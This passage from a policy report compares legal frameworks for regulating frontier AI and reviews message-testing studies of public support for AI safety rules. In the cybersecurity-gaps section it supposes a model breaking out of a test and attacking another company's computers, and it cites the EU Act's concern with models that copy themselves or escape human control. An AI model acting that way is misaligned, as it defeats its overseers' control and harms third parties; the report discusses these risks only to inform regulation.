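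The process is also too slow. Twenty-two months per standard is tolerable for rules on tree trimming, but frontier developers release several models in that time. A drafter could reduce the harm from delay by letting the regulator issue temporary standards when the industry body misses a deadline, a power FERC lacks under this section.

The grid statute restricts state law less than the Senate's 2026 AI draft does. States may act on the safety, adequacy and reliability of their own electric service as long as they do nothing inconsistent with a federal standard.

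### Product safety and consumer protection

American law deals with dangerous or misdescribed goods through lawsuits, recalls and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These developed separately, and a frontier AI bill that invokes "consumer protection" needs to specify which of them it would use.

#### Lawsuits and recalls

Judges created most product liability law, state by state. In 1963, after a power tool injured a man, the California Supreme Court held in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* that a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. For a design defect, many courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. People who win these cases receive money after the harm has happened.

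U.S. law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Product liability needs no regulator and no list of hazards, and in most states bystanders can sue as well as buyers. But it deters a developer only up to the value of its assets, because a disaster that does ten times that much damage costs shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts the company. Causation can also be hard to establish. If a criminal uses a model to help make a weapon, the developer will argue that the crime, not the model's design, caused the deaths. A bill can address this by stating that misuse the developer should have foreseen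 does not break the chain of causation.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt as a result. The commission can also order a company to repair or replace the product or refund its price. Withdrawing a hosted model is easier than collecting faulty heaters from people's homes, but published weights are harder to recall than either. The act covers goods for personal and household use, so it would not cover a model that a developer sells only to laboratories or banks.

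#### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition. In 1938 it extended the law to cover "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so the agency could protect consumers without proving harm to a rival business. The phrase is broad enough to cover AI without a new law.

The breadth of this power has provoked a political backlash before. In the 1970s the FTC used its authority over "unfair" practices aggressively and proposed restricting television advertising to children. Congress curbed the agency in 1980, and in 1994 wrote a narrower test into the statute. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Stretching a familiar consumer protection power to cover catastrophic risk would probably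 provoke a similar reaction.

Deception is the easier case to prove. The FTC must show a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer publishes a safety framework and ignores it, the FTC can argue that it deceived its customers. But this standard holds developers only to their own promises, so a developer that makes few promises has few to break. A 2026 Senate proposal would narrow that gap by requiring developers to make disclosures, with the FTC enforcing the rules.

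An unfairness claim does not depend on a promise. The FTC has brought such claims against companies with poor data security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld that use in a case against the Wyndham hotel group, after hackers stole its guests' payment card data. A later case, against a small medical laboratory called LabMD, shows the difficulty of applying unfairness to catastrophic risk. The FTC ordered LabMD to improve its security after a file of patient records was exposed. In 2016 the appeals court in Atlanta suspended the order, doubting that a harm could be "likely" when its probability was low. In 2018 the same court threw the order out because it demanded "reasonable" security without specifying what the company had to do.

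On that reading, the FTC could do little under the unfairness test about a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death, even though the expected harm is enormous. A frontier bill that relies on the FTC should therefore define the violation, for example as releasing a model without completing a specified test. The agency would then have to prove only that the developer had not completed the test.

The remedies are mostly orders about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks them. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC's main route into court does not let it recover consumers' money. In a settlement the same year, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. That remedy is the most relevant to AI and the closest in American consumer law to the forced withdrawal of a model.

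### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Commission modeled its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on EU rules for machinery and toys. The legislation sets general requirements, European standards bodies turn them into technical detail, the maker checks its own product or pays an outside body to do so, and national authorities can remove a product that fails. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the Act as applying to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and put its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement.

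ChatGPT was released while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and a general-purpose model has no single use by which to classify it. The European Parliament wanted rules for the models themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred codes of conduct. The December compromise added a separate chapter on these models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

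Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Examples in the Act's preamble include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer of a model in this category must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft.

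Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how to do this. Developers can sign it or show that they comply in another way. Under the code, developers must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the chapter. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but developers don't need its permission to release one.

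#### What the 2026 delay changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its ordinary product-safety requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated these amendments from a larger package and hurried them through before the high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August. The amendments became law on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the remaining high-risk deadlines in 2028.

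The systemic-risk duties had applied since August 2025 and stayed in place. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, warned its members against reading the delay as a general slowdown, since the AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement on 2 August 2026 as planned. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the same amendments settled that the office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one company makes both, with exceptions in areas such as policing, border control and finance.

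A main reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. A frontier bill that depends on outside standards carries the same risk as the grid law did. The EU reduced that risk for frontier models by using a code that a smaller group could finish in under a year.

The Act is useful evidence about reframing because the EU borrowed the legal model of product safety while openly naming weapons and loss of control as concerns of the added chapter. Product safety law supplied a regulator, duties that apply when a product is placed on the market, and a power to withdraw products. The catastrophic justification kept the duties broad. Stating that justification openly exposed the rules to political attack, which the EU could absorb because it already had a large bill in progress. The timing also matters, because the EU passed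 these rules before the companies concerned were as large as they are now.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has support from politicians in both American parties, which makes it look like the safest of the familiar legal models, but Congress has rejected or avoided most general security requirements for private companies.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012, from Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, covered only infrastructure whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or damage to national security. Its supporters framed the bill in terms of both cybersecurity and catastrophe, repeating the defence secretary's warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Under the original version, industry and government would have drafted general security practices together, and these would have become mandatory after a set period. In the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*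 (2012), Lieberman told the Senate that the bill clearly would not reach 60 votes, so the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered partial immunity from lawsuits to companies that adopted them.

The concession did not work. The Senate voted 84–11 to begin debate, as Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012* reported in July, but ending debate took 60 votes. Attempts to end it failed 52–46 on 2 August and 51–47 on 14 November, according to the U.S. Senate's official table.

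Opponents complained, Next TV reported, that agencies which already regulated infrastructure could still turn the voluntary standards into binding rules. Senator Saxby Chambliss objected that the businesses concerned did not support the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley doubted the regulator, the Department of Homeland Security, which he said had spent nearly $500 million over five years on a security programme for chemical plants and had only just begun to approve plans for more than 4,000 sites. Both senators also complained that the majority had limited amendments. The softer requirement answered only the objection about regulation, and only in part. This is a single case from an election year, but drafters should note that the sponsors gave up the central obligation before securing any votes in return.

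#### The laws that passed

Three years later the Senate dropped security standards and turned to information sharing. It passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act by 74–21, with the support of the US Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the 2012 bill. Hunton's *Senate Passes Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* lists the vote and the supporters. The act lets companies share signs of an attack with each other and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits when they do, but sharing is voluntary. According to the Congressional Record, one senator who supported the act told colleagues it was "better than nothing" but "far, far too weak".

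According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities want it extended to 2035.

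A mandatory law followed in March 2022, after hackers had broken into federal agencies through the software company SolarWinds and a ransomware attack had shut the Colonial fuel pipeline. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act as part of a spending law. Companies must report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The evidence required for an incident report is whatever leads the company to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If the company does not report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Justice Department.

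None of this binds anyone until the agency issues a final rule. The agency missed its statutory deadline, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was still waiting for White House review. Congress has also returned to voluntary measures. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a September bill from Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz that responds to a major Chinese intrusion into phone networks with voluntary best practices.

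Through the 2005 grid law, utilities had mandatory cybersecurity rules years before the 2012 vote, in which Congress declined to impose such rules across the economy. In 2008 FERC approved NERC's first set of security standards and ordered 106 changes to them. This is the best example in these histories of a familiar legal model working as its advocates hope. It worked because the law's definition of a reliability standard explicitly includes cybersecurity protection, so FERC did not have to argue that "reliability" covered it.

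#### What a frontier rule would gain and lose

Cybersecurity law is the natural place for weight security, and its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than the 15 days that SB 53 allows for most incidents. Frontier developers might want the 2015 act's protection from antitrust and other lawsuits when they warn each other about attacks. Extending that protection to information about dangerous model behaviour would take a small amendment and no new regulator.

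Cybersecurity is a discouraging model for a bill with mandatory tests or audits, because it is the field in which Congress has most recently and clearly declined to impose them. Congress accepted immunity easily and reporting after major attacks, but refused general standards even in voluntary form.

### Gaps in the borrowed models

The table compares the six requirements common in frontier proposals with current law. For the grid, it instead shows what a copy of the 2005 statute would allow.

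| Requirement | Grid reliability law | US consumer protection | EU systemic-risk duties | US cybersecurity law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Possible as a standard | Enforceable if the developer publishes one | Required, though not in full public form | None |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Barred unless the drafter removes the safety exclusion | None | Required | None |
| Outside audit | Yes | Only through an order against one company | Expected under the code, with exceptions | None |
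| Incident reports | Yes | Hazardous household products only | Required | Required once the rule is final |
| Weight security | Yes, as cybersecurity protection | Only if poor security is unfair or contradicts a promise | Required | Voluntary for most companies |
| Power to stop a release | Limits on operations, as a sanction | Court or agency order | Withdrawal after release | None |

The most serious gap in product law is the model that a developer uses only inside its own company. Such a model has no buyer to deceive or injure, so consumer law has little to act on. The EU's preamble excludes a developer's own model from the chapter when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Yet a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released, and it may already be writing the company's code or running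 its experiments. SB 53 has a separate clause that requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A federal bill built on product law would need a similar clause, triggered at the end of training or at first internal use instead of at sale.

Harm to third parties is a different problem, because the people a pathogen infects never agreed to the developer's terms of service and may not know that a model was involved. The FTC's test covers injury to consumers, and a court could read "consumers" narrowly. Product liability covers bystanders, but only after they are hurt. The simplest fix is to define the protected group as "any person" and let a public authority act on risk to that group without having to identify a victim.

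Cybersecurity law has the opposite gap, since it mainly protects computer systems from attackers and not people from the systems. If a model explains how to culture a virus, no computer system has been breached, so its developer has no incident to report. If a model breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers, the victim might have a duty to report while the developer has none. The grid statute defines a cybersecurity incident as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that disrupts essential equipment or attempts to, and lawyers could argue about whether software can act maliciously. A frontier bill can avoid that argument by defining an incident by what the model did, such as gaining unauthorised access, and by requiring the developer to report it.

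## Testing which messages move the public

A drafter who has settled the duties and the legal model still has to justify the bill in public. Message tests, which compare people's responses to different wordings, can show whether a familiar justification wins more support than one based on catastrophic risk.

Researchers ran several such tests of messages about AI in late 2025 and early 2026. In the three that compared themes, messages about extinction or runaway AI ranked at or near the bottom. The messages that ranked higher were mostly about jobs, children, copyright and the environment. Only one of the three tested anything close to an infrastructure message.

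### How message tests work

The cheapest method is best-and-worst choice, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent sees a few messages from a longer list, picks the most and least compelling, and repeats this with other combinations. A simple score for a message is its "best" picks minus its "worst" picks, divided by the number of times people see it. A message seen 1,000 times, with 300 "best" picks and 200 "worst" picks, scores 0.1.

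Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people give most messages similar high marks. But the scores are relative to the other messages on the list, so they don't show how many people a message persuades. Every respondent also sees messages, so there is no control group.

A randomised trial solves this by assigning people by chance to read different messages, or no message, and then asking everyone the same questions. Its drawback is the number of people it needs. Suppose 70% support a rule under one justification, and a drafter wants to know whether another would raise support to 75%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Those choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people per group:

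*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about 5,100 people per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. A trial with 200 people per group would miss a real five-point gain about four times in five. Many message tests are too small to reliably detect the gains that reframing could plausibly produce, so "no significant difference" often means only that the study was too small to find one.

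#### Measuring what people do

People may also agree with a message without acting on it. Signing a petition or writing to a representative takes effort, and people are poor at predicting whether they will do so. Some trials therefore give participants a real petition and count the signatures.

A message's effects on attitudes and on actions can differ widely. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers used AI to persuade people on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Every persuasion strategy they compared raised petition signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. The same strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not significant. A study that measured only attitudes would have concluded that some effective strategies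 did not work. These effect sizes will not carry over to a one-sentence slogan, but the results are a good reason to measure both attitudes and actions.

Field trials test messages on people going about their ordinary business. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one that researchers ran with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion UK. They placed Facebook adverts for local climate events in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff, reaching more than 350,000 users. They varied the images and whether the text was an urgent instruction or a polite invitation. An advocate could test messages for an AI bill in the same way, using adverts that give different justifications and link to the same petition.

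### Extinction against jobs, children and the environment

The most cited American test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 using best-and-worst choice. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion to get more people to act on AI risk. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions and saw four randomly chosen messages in each, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

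Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one sentence to another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

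With only three messages per theme, one weak message can change a theme's ranking. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered its theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. This problem may have affected the existential risk theme less, since that theme did badly with nearly every group, but three sentences are a small sample of the ways to describe catastrophe.

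The jobs result is weaker than it looks because respondents only said which messages would make them most likely to act, and the survey gave them no action to take. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even strong worry about jobs may not lead to political action.

#### Why extinction messages did badly

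Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these mechanisms from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

The paper's own results fit the third explanation best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they outperformed messages about inequality, which do not. This may be because people can already picture what such weapons do. The paper makes a similar argument about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected opinion at a time when millions of viewers had lived through the Second World War.

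A smaller piece of evidence supports the same conclusion. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study that compared stories about AI harms. The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports.

This matters to drafters because SB 53 already covers models that help people make such weapons. An advocate who wants to avoid talking about extinction can describe a specific weapons incident instead of switching to outages and fraud. That may be more persuasive than describing the end of humanity, and unlike a reliability message, it justifies the requirement already in the law.

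Trippenbach and colleagues think that global security worries at the time raised the middling score for weapons, and they point out that fieldwork ended days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is useful to an advocate who needs Republican votes, although the study does not show whether the messages changed anyone's view of AI regulation.

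#### A trial that counted signatures

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, designed a randomised trial to test which messages about AI lead people to act. In its proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek funding, the lab wrote that many people were concerned about AI but few were doing anything about it. It planned to split a representative sample into eight groups, give them messages about different harms, and measure both what they intended to do and concrete steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

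In March 2026, the lab reported results from a pre-registered trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers recorded their analysis plan before seeing the data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering comparison later. In a published summary, environmental harms score 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

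An index usually combines several answers and rescales them, so the extinction message's score of 14 does not mean that it produced a seventh as many signatures as the environmental one. If the final trial kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With groups of that size and a signing rate of about 25%, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. The gap between the top and bottom themes is probably real, but the order of the themes in the middle is much less certain.

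Jobs ranked well below the environment in the British trial but first in the American survey, which had no environmental theme. These results do not contradict each other, because the countries and methods differ. However, the "best message" is only the best of those included. If a list omits reliability or cybersecurity, the results do not show where they would have ranked.

A separate online experiment on AI's energy use, by the economist Abel Brodeur and his co-authors, supports the environmental result. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies of AI-enabled technology. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

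The Social Change Lab trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people responded more to current harms that affected people they felt responsible for. These are associations, so they do not prove that making someone angry would make them sign. But they suggest a risk for advocates of reliability language. Its calm, technical tone might make a rule acceptable to more people while giving them less reason to campaign for it.

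News coverage changes the answers too. Anger about child safety rose in participants' written comments during the week of heaviest coverage of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generating nude images of real people. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Earlier events such as the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety had barely affected these searches. Search data are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone who searches for regulation may oppose it.

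People notice infrastructure mainly when it fails. Electricity reliability had support in Congress before 2003, but that year's blackout made it urgent. A reliability message about frontier AI could likewise test poorly in a quiet month and well after a large outage, so advocates should not treat one result as permanent.

#### Whether extinction messages crowd out other concerns

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three pre-registered experiments in which warnings of catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They worried more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they read.

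The finding of no effect comes from a sample of about 10,800 people, large enough that a drop of more than a few points would probably have shown up. The experiments do not show that extinction headlines lead to support for any particular rule, or to action.

These results are compatible with the message tests, since warnings about extinction can raise concern and still be less effective than other messages at motivating someone to sign a petition. An advocate could therefore lead with a concrete harm and mention catastrophe later, with little risk that either message would cancel the other's effect.

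### The closest test of an infrastructure message

A British study came closest to testing the strategy this report examines. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults, conducted between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Respondents listened to recordings of five messages in random order. While each one played, they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found it, with 50 as neutral. Afterwards they gave a considered rating.

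| Message | Proposal | Slider after ten seconds | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Make AI companies get consent and pay before using people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Keep digital infrastructure safe by giving the UK's AI Security Institute legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | Give workers and unions a seat at the table | 61.9 | 72.2 |
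| Long-term risk | Prevent runaway AI by keeping it under human control and building safeguards now | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | Adopt flexible, risk-based rules to make the UK a leader in trusted AI | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The regulator message opened with safe, reliable and publicly monitored infrastructure, which is close to what advocates of reframing have in mind. After ten seconds it was 7.5 points ahead of the message about runaway AI. In the considered ratings, which people gave after hearing the whole message, it led by only 2.3 points. The slider and the rating are different instruments, so the two leads are hard to compare exactly, but the drop suggests that infrastructure language mostly helps a message in its first few seconds.

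Even that small lead may not come from the infrastructure wording, since the two messages proposed different policies. The infrastructure recording ended by proposing a named body with specific powers, while the runaway AI recording asked for safeguards in general. The slider data suggest that much of the support came from the proposal. Between 30 and 42 seconds, as the recording described the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, support rose by 11 to 18 points in each of the six attitude groups into which Stone divides the public. The gap between the most and least favourable groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

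This is encouraging for drafters who want strong requirements. A power to switch off unsafe systems is close to the power to stop a release, which state laws have left out. In this test, the switch-off power united people where an advocate might have expected it to lose them. The infrastructure language may have made the audience more receptive, but the study didn't test this by pairing the same powers with a warning about runaway AI.

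The message about runaway AI came fourth of five in the British ratings, but its score of 70.4 was well above neutral and only five points below the winner's. British respondents found warnings about catastrophe fairly persuasive, though less so than some other messages. A reader of the American survey could easily conclude that the public rejects such warnings, because forced choice turns modest differences into a clear ranking.

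#### What people said about infrastructure

Stone followed the survey with five focus groups in April 2026. Some participants dismissed the idea of losing control of AI. One compared it to the Y2K scare, and another thought people could just unplug it. An NHS clinician liked the infrastructure message and said that treating AI as a kind of plumbing was "exactly right", but that the missing part was the power to switch systems off.

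A senior engineer objected to the word "audit". He thought aviation safety was a better model than financial auditing, and proposed specific evaluation tests, public incident reports and an order to withdraw a system "following verified harm". His version uses more accurate engineering language but is a weaker rule, because the regulator could act only after somebody had been hurt. The change would be easy to miss in a bill because it looks like a technical correction.

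The report recommends describing AI as infrastructure that people build, test and maintain, arguing that this makes regulation feel like quality control. It bases this on how people explained AI in their own words. Stone coded 2,758 written answers for metaphors and found that 21.9% of the metaphors described a machine and 23.8% a brain or body. Only about 2% described a journey, the most common metaphor among politicians and other elites. Drawing on metaphors people already use is a sensible way to generate messages, but their popularity does not show that they would persuade anyone.

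Stone also thinks technical language fails with a group he calls Alarmed Populists, who make up about a fifth of the public. Nearly all of them are worried about AI, and hardly any trust the government to control it. Yet they gave the infrastructure message 79, two points more than they gave the message about runaway AI. They may care more about a concrete power than about the words used to describe it.

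#### Adding a few words to the same question

The study's cleanest test of wording concerned national sovereignty. Interviewers asked everyone how important it was for the government to create strong laws on AI, using one of three randomly assigned versions of the question. One gave no justification, another added "rather than relying on technology from the United States", and a third added "before China does".

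The American ending raised support by ten points nationally and the Chinese ending by two. Among Alarmed Populists, the share who thought such laws important minus the share who did not rose from 41 points to 74 with the American ending. With roughly 180 people per version, that jump is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the undecided group Stone calls the Uncertain Middle, the same measure fell from 37 to 21 with the Chinese ending, but with only about 100 people per version this could easily be noise.

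A short phrase can move support by ten points, at least when it gives people something to resent. The ending that named a geopolitical rival gained little support, which is less encouraging for cybersecurity messages because they often rely on foreign threats. Americans may respond to that ending differently from Britons, however.

Another of the study's comparisons is weaker. Respondents answered policy questions, saw information about AI companies and answered the questions again. The lead for letting government investigate, audit and halt risky systems grew from 57 points to 62. Since nobody answered twice without seeing the information, the information may have caused the change, or people may simply have become firmer in their views after thinking about AI for longer.

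### Reframing climate policy

None of these studies compared a reliability, consumer protection or cybersecurity justification for a frontier safety rule with one based on catastrophic risk for the same rule. The nearest evidence comes from climate policy, where advocates have long argued that people who doubt or ignore climate warnings would support emissions cuts for other reasons.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested whether replacing the usual justification for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, reducing the risks of climate change, would raise public support. The alternatives were benefits for technological innovation and green jobs, for communities, or for health. In two survey experiments with 1,675 participants in total, these alternatives did not reliably raise support, and Bernauer and McGrath concluded that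 their value was unclear at best.

The parallel with AI is close, because the policy stayed the same while the reason for it changed from a distant danger to a familiar benefit. Even with both experiments combined, the 1,675 participants amount to only about 420 for each of the four justifications, enough to detect a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The study is good evidence against a large gain from reframing, but it is too small to show whether there is a gain of two or three points, which could still matter in a close vote.

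Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2016) were more optimistic. In *Co-benefits of Addressing Climate Change Can Motivate Action Around the World*, they surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. These expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important, and the link also held among people who doubted that climate change is real. However, the survey measured existing beliefs. People who already expect emissions cuts to create jobs may support them for that reason, but the survey does not show that an advert can create that expectation.

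A later, larger experiment by Dasandi and colleagues (2022), *Positive, Global, and Health or Environment Framing Bolsters Public Support for Climate Policies*, tested messages on 7,500 people in five countries. Health messages increased support, and so did messages about the environment itself. Wording could therefore help, but advocates did not have to abandon the environment as their theme.

Reframing could work better for AI than for climate. People had argued about climate policy for decades by the time of these experiments, and many had opinions that a paragraph would not change. Fewer people have fixed views about whether an AI developer should commission an outside audit. But polls already find large majorities for stronger AI rules, which leaves less room for any new justification to add support. Lack of public attention is a more serious problem than lack of support. In a 2025 Seismic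 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

### How to test reliability and cybersecurity wording

An advocate who plans to rely on reframing should fund the missing test before drafting a campaign. Every participant would read the same short description of a rule, such as a duty to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and a power to block it if it fails. One group would see no justification. Each of the others would see one, based on reliability, consumer protection, cybersecurity or a specific catastrophe such as a weapons attack. The rule must be identical across groups to avoid the problem in the British study, which could not separate the effect of its infrastructure wording from the effect of its proposal.

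Comparing three alternatives with the catastrophic justification increases the risk that at least one will appear more persuasive by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% error rate by three. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would then require about 1,660 people per group instead of 1,250. Five groups would require about 8,300 people, more than twice the size of the Social Change Lab trial but smaller than the Hoes and Gilardi experiments.

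Participants should also see an opposing argument, since a real campaign will have opponents. The most damaging reply to a reframed bill may be that its supporters are really worried about extinction and chose the reliability wording because it polled better. If support falls sharply after people read that, the wording will not hold up in a contested hearing. Offering participants a real petition at the end would show whether support leads to action, and surveying them again a few weeks later would show whether it lasts.

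Finally, the study should ask people what they think the rule covers. Some respondents in the reliability group may think they are supporting fewer outages and more accurate answers. Their support would count in the poll's headline result, but it could disappear if a regulator used the rule to block a popular model because it might help someone make a pathogen.

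## Testing support for the rules themselves

Messages about extinction did badly in the message tests, but rules meant to prevent catastrophe are popular. These findings are compatible because a message test measures which reason moves people most, while a poll about a rule measures only whether they would accept it, for whatever reason. Someone who finds runaway AI far-fetched may still want the government to test powerful models, perhaps because they distrust the companies, worry about fraud or assume that any powerful machine needs checking. All of these people count as supporters in a poll, though few of them would pick the extinction message.

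High support also limits what a new justification can add. Suppose 78% of voters back a rule, 8% oppose it and 14% are unsure. A justification that won over half of the unsure without losing anyone would add seven points. Smaller gains are more likely, and they are hard to detect. By the formula for message trials, showing a rise from 78% to 80% would take about 6,500 people per group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

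A drafter should therefore find out how much support a rule already has before paying to reframe it.

### The AI Policy Institute poll

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. AIPI wrote the questions and ran the poll itself, using online panels that people volunteer to join. In 2023 it had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its earlier questions, and the results were similar. That is reassuring about the panel, but it didn't test AIPI's choice of questions.

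The AI Policy Institute measured support for federal oversight in eight ways and found it ranged from 59% to 78%. Its questionnaire, published as *AI Toplines* (2026), gives the exact wording of each item.

| Policy | For oversight | Against | Opposing case in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, government control |
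| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Faster innovation, foreign competitors |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, government control |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
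| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | Government influence over companies, slower development |

AIPI presents the range as evidence that support survives changes of framing, but the items also describe different policies, so the 19-point gap is not purely a framing effect. The item with the most support contrasted binding standards with having no rules at all. The item with the least support described tests that the government was already running in cooperation with companies, and asked whether people supported them. Some respondents may have cared less about the cooperative scheme because it didn't require anyone to do anything.

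AIPI's report also describes its central questions as including the counterargument, but the question behind the 78% did not include one. It described "no regulation" as leaving AI systems without requirements and making users responsible for illegal activity, and it did not mention innovation, cost or China.

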